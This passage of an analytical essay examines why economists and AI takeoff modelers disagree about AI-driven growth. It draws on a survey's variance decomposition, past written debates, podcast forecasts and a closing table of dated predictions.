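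The rapid scenario falls slightly short of full automation, so the comparison is a little unfair to the economists. People might keep some essential tasks, which would make growth slower than in Korinek and Suh's model. But weak links alone don't easily explain a forecast as low as 3.5%. The economists' forecasts, compounded to 2050, imply output about 40% higher after rapid progress than after slow progress. In the earlier calculation with a σ of 0.3, free cognitive work raised output by 48% if displaced workers could move to other tasks. That calculation left out robots, new investment and faster research.

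In their written explanations, the economists mentioned slow adoption most often. In a summary for general readers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* adds that several of them doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Both reasons concern the economy rather than AI's future capabilities.

### Splitting up the disagreement

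Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's conclusion more formally with a variance decomposition. Variance measures how spread out a set of possible outcomes is. They fitted a bell curve to each respondent's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, once for the overall forecast and once for rapid progress. From these and the stated probability of rapid progress, they inferred a distribution for the other two scenarios combined. They then pooled the respondents and divided the total variance into four parts. These are the economists' results:

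| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The figure in the last row is roughly 50 times smaller than the one in the second, but it would be larger if Cunningham were right about these economists. The other groups show the same pattern. In AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s, the figures are 31.1% for disagreement about growth and 0.4% for disagreement about the scenario.

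About 80% of the variance comes from people's own uncertainty about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, not from disagreement between them. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a thread about the survey that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities. But that figure combines the last two rows, and nearly all of it is individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

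The last row is small partly because of how the method defines it:

disagreement about scenarios = (extra growth from rapid progress)² × variance in the probabilities people give it.

The published figures imply that the pooled average growth forecast for 2025–2029 is only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than under the other two scenarios. If people think rapid progress would barely change growth, their overall growth forecasts will be about the same whether they give it a 5% or a 30% chance.

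The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them give it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. If they all expected rapid progress to add about 7 percentage points to growth, this spread would matter as much as their disagreement about growth within scenarios. If they all expected it to add 27 points, the spread would matter more than ten times as much.

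Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Without rapid progress, the first expects 2.0% growth and the second 2.4%. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for only 3%.

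So Cunningham could be right about people who expect advanced AI to transform the economy, and Karger and colleagues could be right about their respondents, most of whom don't expect this. In that case, the two groups disagree mainly about economics, as long as they have the same AI in mind.

Other results from the survey support this reading. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability predicted 2.6% growth for 2025–2029, while the rest predicted 2.2%. The two groups' forecasts conditional on rapid progress were about equally cautious, at 3.3% and 3.5%. In February 2026, a separate expert group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but the overall growth forecast for 2025–2029 was the same 2.5%. For the late 2040s it was half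 a percentage point higher, at 3.0%.

### Before 2030 and long after it

The survey's dates make the decomposition a weaker test than it seems. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025–2029. The AI in the rapid scenario might not exist until after that period. Even someone who expected it to cause explosive growth could reasonably forecast 3% or 4% for those years.

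The second forecast has the opposite problem because it covers 2045 to 2049, when AI may be equally advanced in all three scenarios. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in every case, and another respondent thought AI's abilities in 2030 would be very weak evidence of its abilities in 2050. People who think this way would barely change their forecast after learning which scenario happened in 2030, even if they expected AI to determine growth.

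The method therefore wrongly counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about growth within a scenario. This happens, for example, when two economists agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about whether machines will be able to do all work by 2045. The 0.3% is best read as the effect of disagreement about AI in 2030 only. A question about growth in the early 2030s would have been a better test.

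This problem affects the decomposition more than the 3.5%. In the rapid scenario, very capable AI would have existed for about 15 years by 2045. One respondent suggested that growth might have surged and slowed again by then, but the economists' median forecast for the earlier period is no higher.

### Did respondents picture the AI described?

Some of the economists' other forecasts are hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper and costs no more than a person would. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 62% of work hours in 2050. Economists also expected about a fifth of the labor force to hold white-collar jobs, as it does now, and unemployment to be 6%.

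Laws, customer preferences and slow adoption could keep people in those jobs. Alternatively, some respondents may have pictured weaker AI than the description called for. One economist compared the growth effects of rapid AI progress to those of personal computers in the early 1990s and of businesses moving online around 2000.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted the scenarios differently, which would make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

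This is a reasonable defense of the decomposition but not of the 3.5%. If most respondents assumed worse robots without saying so, their growth forecasts would all be lower but no further apart. The drop could be large, because Korinek estimates that little of the economy is purely cognitive.

The economists who forecast faster growth also seem to have expected AI to replace more workers. About 23% of economists forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029 if AI progresses rapidly. That group's median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the other economists. Participation was about 62% at the time of the survey.

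The survey form may also have encouraged cautious forecasts. It displayed past growth prominently beside the question, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their answers too close to past rates.

### Answers the method could not use

Some respondents gave inconsistent answers, forecasting overall growth outside the range of their forecasts for the three scenarios. Karger and colleagues asked the experts and superforecasters among them to reconsider, then excluded the answers that remained inconsistent. These corrections made little difference, lowering the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

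The decomposition required a second round of exclusions. Karger and colleagues dropped answers that implied a negative variance for growth in the other scenarios. This happened when people gave a narrow range for growth overall, but a high enough probability of rapid progress and a wide enough range for growth under it. In the main text, they report dropping 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question. Their appendix lists 7% for growth in 2025–2029 and 16% for 2045–2049, and about 40% for the public.

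This method could drop someone whose forecasts are consistent. Suppose someone gives rapid progress an 8% chance and expects 20% growth if it happens, and otherwise expects 2.5% growth with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The correct 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are then about 1.0%, 2.6% and 4.9%. The 8% chance of very fast growth lies entirely above the 90th percentile, so a bell curve fitted to those three numbers doesn't capture it. The curve's variance is therefore too small to be consistent with the forecast for rapid progress, and the method discards the answer.

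Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted curves, rather than the respondents, may be at fault in some cases, but they don't report how many of the dropped answers this affected. The method is most likely to drop people who give a small chance to an enormous change, and for those people the arrival of advanced AI matters most. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions, so a forecast of 30% would count as 10%. They did this to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance.

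### Who answered

The respondents may not represent economists in general, and they don't represent takeoff modelers. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the invited group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Senior and North American economists were underrepresented, so the researchers gave their answers more weight, which lowered the economists' 2045–2049 forecast under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%.

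The AI experts' forecasts are not a substitute for those of takeoff modelers. The researchers recruited the experts mainly from the technical staff of AI companies and from policy institutes, and most people in those jobs have never built a model of economic growth. The experts' median forecast under rapid progress is 5.3%, which is much closer to the economists' 3.5% than to 30%.

The survey is therefore good evidence about the economists' side of the dispute. It shows that most economists who responded would forecast fairly ordinary growth even with very capable AI. But it is weak evidence about why takeoff modelers disagree with them, because few if any takeoff modelers took part. To find out why they disagree, someone would have to ask both groups to forecast growth in the five years after machines become able to do every job.

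## Debates between the two groups

Since 2021, some takeoff modelers have argued directly with economists in reviews, written debates and podcasts. In a few of these exchanges, participants traced the dispute to a single assumption that researchers could then try to measure.

### Economists review Davidson's 2021 report

Several economists read drafts of Davidson's (2021) *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which Open Philanthropy published. Davidson thanks Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Charles Jones for comments, and Anton Korinek, Phil Trammell and others for detailed reviews. Davidson gave at least a 25% chance to a slowdown in which the world economy doubles only about every 50 years, and at least a 10% chance to explosive growth.

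Benjamin Jones thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely, though he declined to give a number. He argued that incomes would rise about 700-fold in 25 years at that rate, while Americans today are only about 100 times richer than someone on the edge of starvation. Davidson replied that much of humanity's past progress had gone into supporting more people, so income per person understates that progress. Jones accepted this and conceded that his choice of 25 years had been arbitrary. A century of 30% growth still seemed absurd to him, but he found a decade more plausible.

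His main objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town sooner and might make traffic worse. For transport to improve by 30% a year, someone would have to keep inventing faster ways to travel. Davidson answered that AI doctors, lawyers and teachers would need little new infrastructure, so output could rise a lot before bottlenecks stopped it.

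They then both calculated what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones found that income would rise by 50%, and Davidson that output would quadruple. Both said they had used a standard value for the strength of bottlenecks, but Davidson used an elasticity of substitution (σ) of two-thirds, while Jones's 50% gain implies a σ of about 0.37. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach Davidson's level in a little over five years and Jones's in about a year and a half. The exchange ended there, and neither asked where the other's number came from. Later evidence somewhat favors Jones, since the best-supported values of σ run from about 0.3 to 0.6.

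Vollrath, a growth economist, accepted that automated research might make productivity explode. He put the chance of this at perhaps 20% if AI could replace people in every task, but he put the chance of explosive growth in output at about zero. He argued that people might use their higher productivity to work 15 hours a week or retire at 35. They would also run out of uses for whatever AI made cheap, since nobody wants a dozen refrigerators, so the Baumol effect would slow growth. Davidson replied that average world income was only about a sixth of the American average, so most people still had a lot of catching up to do. Vollrath called this a good counterargument, but at 30% growth a sixfold rise takes only seven years, and then his objection applies again. GATE can't be used to test this objection because the model has only one kind of output, so its consumers never have to choose between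 products.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek asked what would be growing. He imagined humans and AIs living on two islands. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy wonderful services from them, but those services are a small part of what humans consume, and energy keeps getting more expensive. The AI economy nearly doubles every year while human GDP grows modestly. Korinek called an AI takeoff with a fairly stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios. The model behind his later figure of 18% growth does not include this possibility.

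The reviews changed Davidson's report more than anyone's forecast. Korinek argued that the important question was whether all the inputs an economy can accumulate, taken together, have increasing returns, and Davidson rewrote the argument in those terms. He also edited the abstract after Vollrath complained that the draft seemed to treat explosive growth as the default. In a later comment, Davidson acknowledged that two reviewers thought explosive growth was much less likely than he did, but he still disagreed with them.

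### Clancy and Besiroglu's debate

*The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, is the most detailed debate. Clancy and Besiroglu discussed how AI that can do most or all human tasks would affect growth, so their disagreement was not about whether such AI would arrive. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance. Clancy, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, gave it 10% to 20%, with most of that probability on growth near the low end of the definition.

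Besiroglu began by citing past accelerations in growth and the theory that more researchers produce more ideas. Clancy agreed that standard models predict faster growth when machines can produce ideas, then offered a simple model to explain why automation had not yet had that effect.

Suppose inventing things requires every task on a long list, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, so each of those has about 1% more workers. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. For growth to explode in this model, machines must take over tasks much faster than 1% a year, or take over all of them.

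Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires one or the other. This was the most useful step in the debate, because it turned a question about growth into one about the speed of automation, which economists can try to measure. Jones and Tonetti later tried to measure it for production, and estimated that machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950.

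Besiroglu also argued that bottlenecks were weaker than Clancy implied. He said that with three-quarters of tasks automated, having ten times as many digital workers might raise output as much as doubling all human labor. He also said automation could raise output ten- or a hundredfold even if people still did the last quarter of tasks. These estimates don't fit together well. In an economy with only labor, the estimate for digital workers implies a σ of about one-third, which limits the gain from automation to eightfold, while a hundredfold gain requires a σ of about 0.7.

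Clancy's strongest evidence was that past automation had not accelerated growth, even though machines had replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and people who did calculations by hand, and firms had always had a reason to automate whatever labor was most expensive. Besiroglu gave his usual answer, that earlier machines each automated little. He added that more computing power can make AI better at many tasks at once with less engineering, and said the computing used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade, a 100-million-fold increase. (Doubling at that pace gives only a millionfold increase.) Clancy noted that this growth in computing had not sped up the economy either.

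Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. An AI might have to learn undocumented jobs at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow, and many professions require a license. Rival advertisers could each buy more AI without gaining an advantage. Besiroglu replied that a rich economy could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and could replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy found these replies speculative and said that the bottlenecks together, rather than any single one, could slow automation.

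He finished by arguing that if reasoning is too weak to predict a transformed economy, a large supply of it might transform the economy less than people expect. The argument is clever but not very strong, because machines that could do every job would run experiments and build things as well as reason.

Neither Besiroglu nor Clancy changed his view much. Besiroglu closed by calling any probability from 25% to 75% reasonable, and Clancy did not revise his own estimate. They planned to meet again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

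### When will growth pass 5%?

Takeoff modelers disagree with each other about when growth will accelerate. In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, forecast when US growth would exceed 5% for several years in a row. Barnett expected it in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in about 35.

Erdil helped write the case for explosive growth, but in his median forecast, growth stays below 5% until about 2060. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast 2.5% growth for the late 2040s, which is compatible with his forecast. He and the economists disagree mainly about what happens once AI can replace workers.

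Erdil and Barnett traced their disagreement to agency, the ability to carry out ordinary plans without losing track. Erdil noted that AI could solve hard mathematics but failed a simple puzzle, in which it paid $1 to open each of ten files in search of a $3 prize when the sensible choice was not to play. Barnett thought only one or two such gaps in ability remained and that developers might close them quickly, as they had with games and language. Erdil answered that those successes came during a billionfold increase in computing power, which developers could not soon repeat.

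In 2023 Erdil thought AI able to do any remote job was about 40 years away. By 2025 he had already cut his estimate to 30 years, after progress in mathematics and the revenue of AI companies both surprised him.

### The joint statement of November 2025

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and soon surpassing people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. None of the authors is a growth economist, but their dispute resembles the one between economists and takeoff modelers.

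At a workshop that July, some of them looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Authors from both teams and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within a decade.

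The skeptics here therefore accept more than the surveyed economists, whose growth forecasts rose only modestly when they assumed very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI will arrive soon, because they think building it requires slow feedback from the real world. The statement contains no growth rates, so it doesn't show how much faster they would expect the economy to grow.

The teams still disagree about whether AI can rapidly improve itself. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still considers the normal-technology view correct unless something like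 self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

### Patel's change of view and the November 2026 debate

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has interviewed people on several sides of these disputes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish" about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. In 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But by November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

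The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems, in 88 hours, and had produced hundreds of other important results. Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but AI companies mostly want methods that measurably work, and AI can find those through sustained search. Patel also cites METR's estimate for Anthropic and figures from OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who used AI coding help most went from using about $1,000 of it a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The spending shows that researchers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure what they discovered.

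Patel's new view is about how quickly AI will improve and doesn't include a growth forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Someone could agree with Patel about the pace of AI progress and still expect GDP to respond slowly.

On November 27, Patel hosted Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot. They differ over whether AI can keep improving its own software with a fixed supply of chips, a question that Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies left open. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

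Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 2040. In 2025, he expected AI to be able to do every remote job by around 2055. Full automation is at least as hard, so his forecast is now at least 15 years earlier.

Kokotajlo's forecast has also changed. He and his co-authors agreed in the joint statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later he thought it probably would. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks wrong for mathematics, although people still choose many of the problems.

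### Which methods located the disagreement

The written exchanges worked best when both people used the same example. Jones and Davidson narrowed their disagreement to the value of one parameter, and Clancy and Besiroglu narrowed theirs to a question about speed. But when Clancy listed bottlenecks and Besiroglu answered them one by one, they mostly restated their general expectations, because neither could say how much each bottleneck would slow growth.

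A shared model can make the debate more precise, since people who accept its equations can disagree only about the inputs. The 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and others did this for automated research, and GATE lets skeptics change many of its settings. But changing settings can't add a mechanism the model lacks, such as Vollrath's idea that consumers get bored. Coey's proposed extensions to Jones and Tonetti's model are more useful for disputes about missing mechanisms.

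The survey by Karger and colleagues collected comparable numbers from hundreds of people, which no debate could do. But respondents who pictured different kinds of AI never learned that they had, whereas two people in a debate can ask each other what they mean. The joint statement was precise about the next few years but vague about the years after that, which are the subject of most of the dispute about growth.

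No one in these exchanges reported changing their probability of explosive growth because of an opponent's argument. Jones came closest, with his concession about a single decade. After seeing what AI could do, Erdil and Patel changed their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

### Predictions they have committed to

| Who | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI research is fully automated (slightly more likely than not) | 2027 |
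| Erdil, 2026 | AI can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed | 2027 |
| Joint statement, 2025 | AI may outscore experts on every benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports | 2027 or 2028 |
| Joint statement, 2025 | People still do most jobs | Early 2029 |
| Patel, 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 |
| Barnett, 2025 | US growth exceeds 5% for several years (median) | 2035–2040 |
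| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation (median) | 2040 |
| Erdil, 2025 | US growth exceeds 5% for several years (median) | About 2060 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | People still outperform AI in many jobs | At least 2075 |

The benchmark prediction is only that something is possible, so no outcome can disprove it. The medians are also hard to refute, because a forecaster expects to miss them half the time.

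Only two of the predictions are about growth, and neither is due before 2035. The joint statement reported work on measures that would distinguish its two futures sooner. Nobody in these debates committed to a growth rate for the first few years after AI automates its own research. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, economists and takeoff modelers could both say they had expected whatever growth followed.
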